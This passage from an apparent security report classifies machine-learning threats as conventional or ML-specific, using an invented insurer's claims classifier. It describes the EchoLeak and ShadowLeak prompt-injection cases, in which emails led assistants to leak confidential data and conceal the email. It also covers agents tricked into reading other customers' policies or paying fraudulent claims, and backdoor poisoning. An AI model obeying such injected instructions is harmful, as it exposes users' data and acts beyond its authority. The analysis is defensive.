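The taxonomy's index of attacks is also a poor place to look for infrastructure. Under supply chain attacks it lists only model poisoning, so ENISA's compromised library doesn't appear there by name. (NIST's web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has reported an error on the first page of this index since June 2025, so anyone who uses it as a checklist should look for a corrected version.)

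### Reasons for leaving infrastructure out

Some organisations explain their exclusions by saying that other guides already cover the subject. OWASP gives this reason for leaving out generic threats. ENISA's 2020 landscape does much the same by referring readers to its publications on cloud services, mobile networks and connected devices. ENISA's 2021 report tells readers to consult traditional security standards as well, such as ISO 27001 and NIST 800-53, but it doesn't say that this is why it left infrastructure out, so the reason has to be inferred.

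One good reason to leave supporting infrastructure out of the analysis is that general standards already cover it. They deal with passwords, updates and backups far more thoroughly than a report on machine learning could, and a second version of the advice might contradict theirs.

The people who apply a general standard may not know what protection a model requires. The insurer's storage team might rank files by how much harm their disclosure would do. Photographs of dented bumpers aren't very secret, so under its rules the team puts them in the lowest class and lets many employees edit them. However, the photographs train the classifier, so it matters a great deal who can change them. The machine learning analyst understands this, but if she has left storage out of her analysis, she may never tell the storage team.

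The remaining reasons are inferences about why an author might reasonably exclude infrastructure. One is limited space. ENISA's first report covered 74 threats and its second covered six, which left room to say more about each.

Readers' expertise is another factor, but it favors leaving infrastructure out only for some readers. A report that omits passwords saves a security engineer time. But ENISA also wrote its 2021 report for data scientists, and it says cybersecurity hasn't been at the forefront for their teams for many years. Leaving out infrastructure removes the part these readers are least able to supply themselves.

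An author may also want to draw attention to threats that a standard checklist misses. ENISA comes close to saying this when it writes that machine learning algorithms face "very specific cyber threats" that project teams must consider. A team given a long list that starts with passwords and updates may tick off what it already does and never reach adversarial examples. The concern is fair, but putting the unfamiliar threats first would also address it.

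The research literature may also have influenced the choice. ENISA's 2021 report gives references for each of its six threats: 53 for evasion, 27 for poisoning, 11 for oracle attacks, 5 for failure or malfunction, and 4 each for disclosure and for compromised components. These numbers reflect what researchers publish and are poor evidence of what attackers do, since a stolen password, unlike an evasion, usually doesn't make a publishable experiment. An analyst who builds her list of threats from papers on machine learning will include little infrastructure, whether or not she decided to leave it out.

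### Two routes to a poisoned classifier

An example with invented numbers can show how an exclusion affects a decision. Suppose an attacker can poison the insurer's classifier through submitted claims or stolen storage credentials. Each year, there is a 2% chance that someone succeeds through claims and a 5% chance that someone succeeds through credentials. Assume the two are independent, so success by one route doesn't change the chance of success by the other.

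The classifier is not poisoned only if both routes fail, which has probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. The chance of poisoning is therefore 1 − 0.931 = 0.069, or 6.9%, whereas an analyst who leaves out infrastructure reports 2%.

The insurer can now spend money on reducing the risk. Suppose that examining suspicious claims more closely would halve the risk from the claims route, and that protecting the storage accounts better would halve the risk from the storage route. The insurer could instead inspect every photograph and grade just before training, which we assume would halve both risks because it catches bad data wherever it came from.

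| Action | Claims route | Storage route | True chance of poisoning | Chance in an ML-only analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% | 6.9% | 2% |
| Examine claims more closely | 1% | 5% | 5.95% | 1% |
| Protect the storage accounts | 2% | 2.5% | 4.45% | 2% |
| Inspect data just before training | 1% | 2.5% | 3.48% | 1% |

In the ML-only figures, examining claims more closely appears to cut the risk in half, while protecting the storage accounts appears to achieve nothing. With the supporting infrastructure included, examining claims removes 0.95 percentage points out of 6.9, or about a seventh, and protecting the accounts removes 2.45 points, more than two and a half times as much. Examining claims would be better value only if it cost less than about 39% as much as protecting the accounts.

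As the last row shows, leaving out infrastructure can make even a defence of the model look worse than it is. Inspecting the data before training, a measure specific to machine learning, removes about 3.4 points but appears to remove only one in an ML-only analysis. It therefore looks no better than examining claims, and the insurer may well reject it if it costs more.

The total would change very little if the two kinds of attack were not independent. The same gang might try both routes, or poor supervision might make both easier. If every successful attack through claims fell in a year when an attack through storage also succeeded, the total would be 5%. If the two never succeeded in the same year, it would be 7%. In every case, the ML-only figure is at least three points too low. Overlap can change the value of the defences, though. If it were complete, halving the chance of a successful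 attack through claims would not lower the total, because the storage route would still succeed in all the same years.

Nobody at the insurer knows these probabilities, and real estimates would be rough. But the decision depends mainly on how likely the omitted route is compared with the one in the analysis. If stolen credentials had a probability of 0.1% instead of 5%, the total would be 2.1%, and reporting 2% would not mislead anyone. An analyst who can't put a number on the storage route can still ask the storage team whether a break-in is more or less likely than a successful fraud through claims.

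The 2% is right for poisoning through submitted claims, but a manager who sees only the heading "poisoning" will misread it as the chance that someone poisons the classifier by any route.

How much the analysis misses by leaving out infrastructure also depends on the threat. It misses fairly little for evasion, because the garage owner needs only the claims app and a doctored photograph, although a stolen copy of the weights would make his work easier. For poisoning, it may miss the more likely route of attack. It therefore makes sense to decide threat by threat rather than exclude infrastructure everywhere with a single sentence.

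### Writing an exclusion that others can use

The grid of mechanism and consequence gives a starting point. If a threat has a conventional mechanism and a conventional consequence, such as SQL injection that copies the customer database, an analysis of the classifier can leave it to others. If the mechanism is conventional but the consequence is specific to ML, as when a break-in changes the training photographs, the analyst should at least keep the break-in on the list as a route to the harm, but needn't study how it works.

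She should then write down what she has omitted, who covers it, and what her conclusions assume about it. It is better to name the storage server, the accounts and the library than to write "supporting infrastructure", which is too vague, as the confusion over ENISA's library and hosting examples shows.

The entry for who covers it should name a team or a document that actually covers the omitted part. ENISA's two reports show how easily responsibility can pass from one document to another. The 2021 report builds on the 2020 landscape, which covers cloud infrastructure briefly and refers readers to another publication. Each step is reasonable, but someone who reads only one of the documents may think that the subject has been fully covered. Inside a company, the data scientists and the IT department may each believe that the other looks after the training folder.

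Authors leave their assumptions unwritten more often than any other part of the analysis. In a footnote to its 2020 report, ENISA did state that it treats the data sources for AI as protected and secure. Stating this was good practice, but a useful assumption is narrow enough for somebody to check, and this one is too broad. The same report lists deliberate tampering by a data supplier as a threat, and a supplier that does this isn't a secure source.

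For the claims service, the analyst might record these exclusions:

| Left out | Who covers it | What the analysis assumes | What changes if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins to the photograph store | Storage team | Only five named people can change a photograph or its grade | The estimate for poisoning is too low |
| Theft of staff accounts | IT department | Every account that can read the weights has a second login step | A thief could copy the weights and prepare evasions in private, so limits on queries protect less |
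| Flaws in the image decoder | Team that installs updates | The team installs corrected versions within two weeks | An attacker could take over the server and set grades directly, however well the classifier resists evasion |
| Power cuts and network failures | Cloud company, under its contract | The service is available as often as the contract promises | Claims wait longer, but the conclusions about wrong grades still hold |

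The last column shows which exclusions need attention. If the analyst is wrong about power cuts, her findings on wrong grades still hold. But if she is wrong about the photograph store, her main figure for poisoning is too low, so she should ask the storage team for evidence before relying on its work.

The exclusion can be short. For the photograph store, it might read: "We did not study how someone could break into the photograph store. The storage team covers this in its yearly review. Our estimate of 2% applies only to poisoning through submitted claims. We assumed that only the five people named below can change stored photographs or grades. If others can, the true risk is higher."

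An assumption like this can become false even if the classifier doesn't change. For example, an engineer might copy the photographs to an experimental server that lacks the same restrictions, then train the next version from that copy. The analyst should therefore ask the storage team to confirm the list of five before each monthly retraining, and to check it on the server that the training will use.

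## Classifying threats that fit both groups

An intruder with a stolen storage password can poison the insurer's classifier, and so can a group of garages that submits inflated claims. The two attacks may damage the weights in the same way, but only the intruder breaks into a system. Similar arguments arise over how to classify model theft, model files that run code, prompt injection, attacks on computing time and memory, and agents that exceed their permissions. The mechanism test settles most of these arguments if the analyst applies it to each step of an attack.

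### Poisoning with and without a break-in

The insurer invites claims and trains on the settled ones, so the garages' photographs reach the training folder by the proper route. Other developers are more exposed. Smith and Ingram (2025) point out in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that most organisations rely on data sets that others publish or sell, because labelled data is expensive. Anyone who can contribute to such a data set can influence models whose owners they have never dealt with.

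The intruder's break-in is conventional. Corrupting the weights through training is ML-specific, and it is the whole of the garages' attack.

A second login step may stop the intruder. The insurer can also compute a checksum, a short number that changes if the file changes, for each photograph on arrival, then recompute it before training to find any photograph that someone has replaced. Neither measure affects the garages, whose claims were already misleading when they arrived. The insurer has to counter them by looking for patterns, such as garages that charge far more than others for similar scratches, and by limiting how much of the training set any one garage can supply.

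Garcia's "data-centric" label and OWASP's development-time group would each cover both attacks. That suits someone who has to protect a data set against everything, but someone choosing between a login step and a check on garages needs to know which route an attacker would take.

A related attack involves no training. OWASP describes a customer support system in which several AI agents share a store of product knowledge. An attacker submits a support request containing an invented return policy, one agent saves a summary of it, and other agents repeat the policy to customers until somebody deletes the entry. OWASP classes tampering with such stores as a conventional attack with AI-specific consequences, although this attacker hasn't broken into anything. The attack is probably still conventional, because a help page that published customers' messages unchecked would also mislead people without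 a model. If the stored text contained instructions for the agents instead of a false fact, the attack would be prompt injection.

### Model theft by query, break-in and side channel

Under the mechanism test, stealing the weights file is conventional and extraction through queries is ML-specific. Analysts disagree more about side channels.

A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as its running time, its power use or the radiation from the chip. If one type of network takes longer than another, attackers can use response times to tell which type the insurer uses. OWASP notes that they can also infer what kind of data a model processes and sometimes particular weights. Attackers with physical access can learn much more, and Smith and Ingram cite an attack that extracted entire neural networks from the unencrypted traffic to and from a graphics processor, the type of chip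 that runs most large models.

Side-channel theft is best classed as conventional, because the leak comes from the hardware and software that carry out the calculation. OWASP groups it with theft by break-in. Even when the timing depends on the weights themselves, as it can when software skips multiplications by zero, the weakness is not specific to machine learning. The timing of an encryption program can also depend on its key, and attackers have long recovered keys that way.

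Random delays make timing attacks harder but don't rule them out. Suppose two types of network differ by 1 millisecond in response time, and the insurer adds random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. Averaging *n* timings reduces the noise to 20/√*n* milliseconds, which is 1 millisecond for 400 timings and 0.5 milliseconds for 1,600. Limiting queries therefore helps against timing attacks as well as extraction. It doesn't stop someone in the server room from recording the machine's power use while it serves other customers. To protect against that, the insurer needs shielding or a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of the hardware that isolates the calculation.

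A lawyer valuing the loss might still prefer a single entry for model theft, as under the asset test, because a competitor can do much the same with the model however they got it.

### Model files that run code

Many model files contain instructions as well as numbers. A file in pickle, Python's own format for saving data, lists the steps for rebuilding the saved objects, and a step can call a function. An attacker can add a call that runs commands on the computer as soon as a program loads the file. *Beyond F1* (2026), an evaluation of tools that scan model files, notes that Python's documentation warns about this.

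Even if the weights in such a file are good, the file can harm anything the loading program can access, which at the insurer might include the customer database.

*PickleBall* (2025) found that users download repositories containing pickle models from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, more than 2.1 billion times a month. Almost all malicious models there use pickle. These figures don't show how many of the downloads are malicious. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the site in early 2024, and that others were still being found a year later.

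SafeTensors, a safer format, holds the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, with no place for a function call. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a "weights-only" mode that still reads pickle files but restricts what they can do. *PickleBall* found that 15% of the repositories offering only pickle models include one that this mode can't load, so some users have a reason to turn it off.

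In 2025 the restricted mode turned out to have a flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, reports that in PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 a model file could run an attacker's commands even in weights-only mode. PyTorch's documentation had treated that mode as safe, according to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, the advisory for the flaw. The maintainers fixed the code in version 2.6.0. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and doesn't mark it as known to be exploited.

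This threat is conventional. The attack succeeds before the model has processed any input, and it would work with a file that contained no model. MITRE, the US organisation that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of weakness, classifies it the same way. In April 2026, MITRE added *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* to the list, with one group for weaknesses specific to AI and another for general software weaknesses. Loading untrusted files of this kind appears only in the general group.

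Analysts who sort threats by source are more likely to disagree. Smith and Ingram discuss malicious code and poisoned weights together, as dangers of models downloaded from elsewhere. This grouping helps a buyer decide whether to trust a supplier, but the two threats need different defences. Converting a model to SafeTensors removes the malicious code but leaves any backdoor in the weights. Smith and Ingram also cite research showing that some backdoors appear only after the user compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer bits.

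Scanning files for malicious code is less reliable than loading them safely. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested scanners that Hugging Face uses. One judged files partly by their extensions, so it reported a malicious pickle as "not a pickle". Another flagged models built with the Keras library for having a type of layer that can hold code, regardless of what the code did. Safe loading also has gaps. Keras introduced a safe mode, but Smith and Ingram note that it still used old, vulnerable code to load files from older versions.

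### EchoLeak

The best-documented prompt injection is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before anyone disclosed it publicly. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts without reproducing it.

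The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like normal business text. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions and puts confidential details in a web address in its answer. The employee's device then tries to load an image from that address, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

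Reddy and Gujral matched each step to OWASP's list of risks for language model applications and to its older list for websites. The table gives their website labels and adds a classification under the mechanism test.

| Step | Website label | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The email gets past a filter meant to catch injected instructions | Injection | ML-specific, if the filter is a trained model |
| Copilot retrieves the outside email together with internal files | Broken access control, insecure design | Conventional |
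| Copilot puts the confidential details in a link, which the output filter fails to remove | Injection, insecure design | ML-specific for following the instruction, conventional for the filter's gap |
| The screen tries to load an image from the link | Request forgery, or none | Conventional |
| A trusted Microsoft service forwards the request to the attacker | Request forgery, insecure design | Conventional |
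| Copilot follows an instruction not to mention the email | Logging and monitoring failures | ML-specific |

(Request forgery means getting a server to fetch an address of the attacker's choosing.)

Almost every step of EchoLeak has a plausible label on both lists, so the lists can't be used to decide whether it is a machine learning attack or a web attack. It needed both kinds of weakness. Reddy and Gujral judge that stricter rules on where the interface may load images from would have stopped the automatic leak, and that marking outside text as untrusted would not have been enough. They ran no experiments, so this is a reasoned opinion, but it fits how the attack works because the details can't leave without a request to carry them.

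*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the research agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address containing that information. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so rules in the user's browser couldn't have blocked it, and an employer monitoring its own computers might not have seen it. The injection was much the same as in EchoLeak, but the data left by a different route. Classifying both flaws only as "prompt injection" would omit that route, which determines where to block the leak.

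Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known prompt injection to extract data from a production system. But researchers extracted the data, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such attacks can work, but it doesn't show how often criminals use them. Scorers also disagree about its severity. GCVE's (2025) copy of the public record shows 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft assumed that the attack crosses from one component's authority into another's and does some harm to integrity, while the database's analysts assumed neither.

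### The comparison with SQL injection

In both SQL injection and prompt injection, an attacker supplies data that the system treats as an instruction. MITRE's *CWE-1427* classifies prompt injection as a type of command injection, in which a program builds a command from outside text. Microsoft's labels for EchoLeak also fall under injection. The copy of the EchoLeak record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists command injection, and GCVE's later copy lists the broader category of injection. Neither copy uses CWE-1427, which had existed since November 2024.

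David C of the National Cyber Security Centre considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, because a language model has no boundary between instructions and data for a programmer to enforce. The model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers who accept the comparison may expect a complete fix and build systems that depend on one.

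David C instead compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program that an attacker with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for him. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to limit what the system can do when someone fools the model, and to avoid using language models where the remaining risk is too high.

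The disagreement matters most for remedies. MITRE rates cleaning up user input as highly effective against prompt injection. That is plausible in its own example, where a program asks the user for two CWE identifiers, puts them in a prompt and has a chatbot explain the difference. The programmer can reject anything that isn't a well-formed identifier. The insurer could do the same for a policy number, which leaves no room for a sentence. But a claim letter has to contain sentences, and David C warns against filters that block known phrases because attackers can reword an instruction in endlessly many ways. So the comparison with SQL injection holds for inputs with a fixed form but is misleading for free text, and handling free text is usually the reason for having a language model.

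A patch for one product doesn't show whether a threat is specific to machine learning or shared with other software. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists recorded flaws, including one that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract private content in GitLab, a service for developing software. GitLab told users to upgrade. The upgrade fixed that flaw, but prompt injection remained possible elsewhere.

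Following an injected instruction is ML-specific, since it depends on what the model learned to do with text. MITRE partly disagrees, because its list puts prompt injection in both groups. Three of the four weaknesses it calls specific to AI also appear among the general ones. The exception is failure to handle adversarial examples. MITRE describes the general group as weaknesses that frequently appear in software without AI, but prompt injection can't occur in such software. MITRE acknowledges that distinguishing AI attacks from the weaknesses that underlie them is still difficult, and it expects to update the list often.

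### Exhausted computing time and altered weights

The computing time a sponge example can waste depends on the model. The insurer's classifier might shrink every photograph to the same size and perform the same multiplications on it, in which case a strange photograph takes about as long to process as a normal one. The language model is more exposed because it writes one token at a time until it produces a signal to stop or reaches a limit. An attacker who finds text that keeps it writing can occupy the server with a letter of ordinary length.

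Suppose each token takes 0.02 seconds to generate, so a normal reply of 200 tokens takes 4 seconds. A letter that leads to a reply of 4,000 tokens takes 80 seconds. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends limiting how often each user can call a model, but a limit of 60 letters an hour would still allow 4,800 seconds of work, more than one machine can do in that hour. If the insurer also caps replies at 400 tokens, the most work a user can cause in an hour falls to 480 seconds.

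OWASP lists resource exhaustion as an AI-specific threat, alongside evasion and prompt injection. That is right for sponge inputs, meaning text that exploits how the model has learned to continue or stop. It is less convincing for a claimant who uploads a 5,000-page letter, since almost any program takes longer to process a longer document. A security engineer might call even sponge inputs conventional, because ordinary software also has inputs that cause far more work than their size suggests, and the remedy is the same limit on time or length. That is a fair reason to have the engineer who sets such limits handle the threat, but someone still has to test the model to find the inputs.

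Hardware faults can change a model's weights directly. Memory chips store bits as electric charges, and rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of a chip can change a bit in the row beside it. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. An attacker who runs a program on the same machine may be able to use it to change another program's data without write permission.

The damage depends on which bit changes. The linear classifier that graded the dented door might store a weight of 0.1 as a 16-bit floating-point number. Changing the lowest bit alters the weight by less than 0.0001. Changing the top bit of the exponent, the part that sets the number's scale, multiplies the weight by 65,536, to about 6,550. If the pixel it applies to has a brightness of 0.5, that pixel now adds more than 3,200 to the score, while the other 999 pixels together can shift the score by at most 99.9 in either direction.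 The classifier will grade nearly every car as having minor damage. Deep networks combine their weights in more complicated ways, so the effect of one changed bit is harder to predict.

The consequence is specific to ML, but the mechanism is conventional, because the weakness is in the memory chip and would be there even if the chip held payroll records. A skilled attacker can pick the bit by studying what the model has learned, which increases the damage but doesn't create the weakness. Memory with error correction repairs most single-bit changes. For live weights in general, OWASP recommends access control, checksums and trusted execution environments. The insurer would have to run the checksum on the copy in memory, since the file on disk is still correct.

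### Agents that exceed their permissions

Suppose the insurer makes the language model an agent that can look up policies and pay claims without waiting for a clerk. A letter contains a hidden instruction to read a neighbour's policy. The agent follows it, and the database allows this because the agent's account can read every policy.

OWASP defines agent escape as an agent using a tool or system that it isn't authorised to use, or going beyond its assigned task. In jailbreaking, a user gets a model to ignore its safety restrictions while it stays inside its boundary, for example by writing text that it should have refused to write. OWASP treats jailbreaking mainly as a problem in the model's reasoning and escape mainly as a failure to enforce policy in the infrastructure. It warns that confusing the two leads to controls that work only partly against either.

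In OWASP's example, a user jailbreaks a coding agent over eight messages until it tries to list files it would have refused to look for at the start. The jailbreak works, but the agent doesn't escape its sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The sandbox blocks access outside one directory, so the command returns nothing.

The insurer can build a similar check by having the database take the number of the claim in progress and return only the matching policy. The request for the neighbour's policy then fails, even if the letter led the model to make it. David C passes on the rule that while a model processes information from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a claimant's letter therefore shouldn't be able to read other people's policies, because the claimant can't.

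The missing check is a conventional weakness, and MITRE also puts missing authorisation and unnecessary privileges only in its general group. The hidden line that prompted the attempt is ML-specific. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, would give the hidden line more weight. They divide threats to agents among infrastructure, tools, agent behaviour and the model. They put acting beyond a caller's authority under behaviour, because testers generally have to interact with a running agent to see it. That makes sense for planning tests, but anyone who reads the permissions on the agent's account can see that it has access to every policy, without interacting with the agent.

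OWASP acknowledges that its approach has a limit. If the insurer allows the agent to pay claims of up to £5,000, and a hidden line makes it pay a fraudulent claim for £4,000, the payment passes every permission check and the whole attack is ML-specific. Checks are also hard to add later if the developers relied on the prompt alone to tell the agent which tools to use.

### Recording mixed cases

| Threat | Way in and weakness | Harm | What removes or limits it | Best classification | Who might disagree |
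|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Misleading contributions to the training data, or a break-in to storage | Wrong grades | Checks on contributors, or better access control | ML-specific, after a conventional step if there is a break-in | Garcia, who would call both data-centric |
| Model theft | Queries, a break-in, or traces such as timing | A competitor has the model | Query limits, access control, hardware protection | ML-specific by query, otherwise conventional | Anyone who sorts by asset |
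| Model files that run code | A downloaded file that calls functions when a program loads it | Anything the program can reach | SafeTensors, updated libraries | Conventional | Anyone who sorts by source, as Smith and Ingram do |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in text that the model reads | Leaked data, wrong decisions | No complete remedy, but limits on access and output reduce the harm | ML-specific, usually with conventional steps after it | MITRE, which lists it in both groups |
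| Exhaustion and memory faults | Text that keeps the model writing, or a changed bit in memory | Slow service, wrong grades | Limits on length and time, error-correcting memory | Sponge examples ML-specific, memory faults conventional in mechanism | Engineers who see sponge examples as ordinary overload |
| Agent escape | A missing permission check, often after prompt injection or a jailbreak | Actions outside the agent's task | Checks outside the model | Conventional, often after an ML-specific step | Yang and colleagues, who stress agent behaviour |

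Several of these classifications depend on a condition or an earlier event, so the analyst should label each step of an attack separately. For each step, she records the weakness, its place in the grid of mechanism and consequence, and what would stop the step.

MITRE's list already has a term, "chain", for a set of weaknesses that an attacker must be able to reach one after another. In one example from its entry for prompt injection, a tool uses a language model to write database queries, and injected text leads the tool to run the attacker's Python code. Some published records also carry more than one label. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows two for a flaw in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, one for prompt injection and the other for including functionality from an untrusted source. An attacker could prepare a project whose files replaced the AI assistant's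 instructions when a developer opened it. A maintainer who saw only the prompt injection label might work on the prompt but continue to load instructions from untrusted projects.

When it isn't obvious where one step ends, a practical test is whether two different measures would each have stopped the attack at that point. In EchoLeak, a model that ignored the instruction would have kept the confidential details out of the link, and a better output filter would have removed the link. The link step should therefore have two rows, one for each weakness.

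Labelling each step of an attack separately can distort a count of threats. EchoLeak has six or seven rows, depending on how finely the analyst divides it, while a stolen password may have one. If she adds up rows to find the share of ML-specific threats, the attacks that researchers have described in most detail will dominate the result. She should count attacks instead, with a separate total for those that have both ML-specific and shared steps.

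## Assigning controls, owners and legal duties

An ML-specific threat may need a conventional control. For example, if a hidden line in a claim letter makes a language model put a script in its reply, a web programmer can stop the script from running. A conventional attack may also need an ML-specific control. If an intruder uses a stolen password to replace training photographs, the break-in is conventional, but a data scientist may catch it by testing the finished classifier.

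This happens because a control acts on a vulnerability, and one threat can depend on several vulnerabilities of different kinds. ENISA chose the controls in its 2021 report by listing the vulnerabilities behind each threat and then looking for measures against each one, so a single threat such as poisoning ended up with a mixture of controls.

### ENISA's 37 controls

ENISA sorts its controls into three groups.

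| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 11 | Give people only the access their role requires, add the model to the inventory of assets, include it in plans for responding to incidents |
| Technical | 10 | Check libraries for known flaws, protect test environments, remove suspicious samples from the training data |
| Specific to ML | 16 | Train on adversarial examples, show users less of the model's output, test a trained model for poisoning |

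The annexes suggest ways to carry out most of these. For the first two groups, ENISA mainly draws on general security standards, ISO 27001/2 and NIST 800-53, for steps such as a second login factor and regular scans for outdated software. For the third, it mainly draws on research papers. To test a classifier for a backdoor, it suggests STRIP, which involves disturbing an input and checking how much the predictions vary. If the insurer lays pictures of other cars over an ordinary photograph, the grade should change from one combination to the next. A photograph with the yellow sticker may keep coming out as severe, because the trigger outweighs everything else. ENISA warns that STRIP can take too much computing time to be practical for large data sets.

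Of the 37 controls in ENISA's report on threats to machine learning algorithms, 21 aren't specific to machine learning. ENISA included them to make clear that machine learning applications also need classic controls to be sufficiently protected. Another good reason to include them is that security teams know how to audit them. ENISA concedes that nobody has validated the ML-specific controls in depth or standardised how to apply them, and that attackers who adapt can get around some.

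The mixture of controls varies by threat. ENISA's annex lists 13 controls for poisoning, 8 of them from the organisational and technical groups. For oracle attacks, which include model extraction, only 2 of the 7 controls come from those groups. That makes sense, since a poisoner has to get something into the training process, often through storage or a supplier, whereas someone extracting a model can use the same input as every customer. The counts don't measure how much each control helps, and one good restriction on access may help more than several weak statistical checks.

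ENISA's three labels for controls also don't always match the expertise a control requires. ENISA labels removing suspicious samples a "technical" control, but the methods it lists come from machine learning research. One is RONI (reject on negative impact), in which a data scientist trains a model with and without a sample and discards the sample if it makes the model worse. ENISA labels reducing the information available about a model "specific to ML", but suggests doing this through a document classification policy, which any security manager could write.

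Some controls work against only one version of a threat. ENISA recommends enlarging the training set to dilute poisoned samples, but says this helps more against poisoning that lowers accuracy than against backdoors. Suppose 200 of the insurer's 10,000 photographs show scratches falsely labelled as severe. Adding 10,000 correctly labelled photographs cuts the poisoned share from 2% to 1%, and the scratches among them contradict the false labels. If the 200 falsely labelled photographs instead show cars with yellow stickers, the new ones probably include no stickers, so nothing in them contradicts the backdoor.

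Controls can also interfere with one another. ENISA recommends models whose decisions people can understand, but notes that they may be easier to attack. It also recommends differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data, but warns that this can make the model much less accurate. A security team can't weigh these trade-offs alone, because it needs someone who knows how accurate the classifier has to be.

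### Dividing the work in the claims service

ENISA states when in a model's life each control applies, but doesn't name an owner. In the claims service, the machine learning team trains the classifier and the security team manages accounts, storage and updates. The table assigns some of the controls against poisoning and model theft to these teams and the insurer's outside suppliers.

| Threat | Control | ENISA's group | Owner | What the owner needs from others |
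|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Restrict who can change photographs and grades | Organisational | Security team | The ML team's list of people who need to change them |
| Poisoning | Remove suspicious samples before training | Technical | ML team | The claims department's record of which garage sent each photograph |
| Poisoning | Test the trained classifier for backdoors | Specific to ML | ML team | A set of photographs that the claims department has checked |
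| Poisoning | Document where the downloaded model came from | Technical | The model's supplier | A customer who asks for this before downloading |
| Model theft | Restrict who can read the weights file | Organisational | Security team | The ML team's list of every copy, including those on test servers |
| Model theft | Show customers the grade without the score | Specific to ML | ML team | A change to the claims app by its programmers |
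| Model theft | Protect rented servers against physical access | Technical | Cloud company | A contract in which the security team requires it |

The group a threat falls into doesn't determine who owns its controls. The three technical controls here belong to the ML team, the model's supplier and the cloud company, not the security team.

Owners depend on each other most in the last column. The security team can set permissions on the weights file in minutes, but those permissions won't protect a second copy if an engineer has left one on a test server. The insurer has less to do for the language model because it never holds that model's weights. The supplier has to protect them, while the insurer protects its own prompt and the key its software uses to call the model.

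Query limits, which ENISA's list doesn't include, can depend on the work of two teams. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a standard from a European standards organisation, requires developers to protect any model that outside customers can call through an API, and gives rate limits as an example. Suppose a fraud ring needs 10,000 graded photographs to copy the classifier, and the ML team allows each account 50 a day. The ring would need 200 days with one account, but only two days with 100 false ones. The ML team can estimate how many queries a copy would take, but the limit works only if the people who check new accounts stop the ring from opening many false ones.

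### The gap over the training folder

Both teams can do everything they promised and still leave the training photographs unprotected.

Suppose the security team encrypts the storage server, requires a second login step and keeps each night's backup for 30 days, while the ML team inspects every photograph and grade on the day it arrives. Each thinks of the server as the security team's job and the photographs as the ML team's. Neither has ever asked who needs write access to the folder, so everyone in the claims department has it.

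On 12 March, a clerk changes the grades on 300 old photographs from minor to severe. The login system doesn't stop her because she has access to them. The ML team inspected these photographs months ago and doesn't look at them again. On 31 March, the team trains the next version of the classifier, which learns from the false grades.

On 20 May, somebody notices that the insurer is paying too much for scratches, and the ML team asks for the old grades back. The last clean backup was made on the night of 11 March, and the security team deleted it on 10 April. Thirty days was too short for training data, where the damage appears only after the next model has been in service for a while, though it was a sensible period for a database whose users complain as soon as a record is missing. ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data after training, if they discover it at all,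 and recommends that operators make sure they can restore a known good state. The security team runs the backups, but it can't choose the right period without knowing how long a poisoned model might go unnoticed.

The two teams could have prevented this with little effort by comparing checksums before training. The comparison would have shown 300 unexplained changes, as long as the checksums covered the grades as well as the photographs. The security team knows how to compute checksums, but the ML team knows when training is about to start, so both teams can easily leave the comparison out of their plans.

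ETSI's standard partly closes the gap by dividing responsibility among developers, who create or adapt a model, system operators, who deploy and maintain it, and data custodians, who control data permissions and integrity. But its rule on training data requires all three groups and end users to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access, so the insurer can't tell from the rule who should act. It also doesn't cover the clerk, whose access was authorised. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as the insurer does.

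The definition of a data custodian is more useful here than the rule. The insurer could give that role to one named person, perhaps the manager in charge of claims records. She would decide who may change a grade, ask the security team to enforce that decision, and have the ML team delay the next training run until she has explained every change since the last one. She could do this without knowing how to configure a server or train a classifier.

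### Guidance that covers both kinds of control

Several public bodies have tried to join conventional security and machine learning security in one document.

ENISA's *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023) arranges security practices in three layers. The first is ordinary security for the computers and networks that host an AI system, the second deals with what AI adds, and the third covers the needs of particular sectors, such as energy or health. The first layer includes the infrastructure that the 2021 report left out of its threats. An insurer that never closes the accounts of staff who leave would start with that layer before considering adversarial training.

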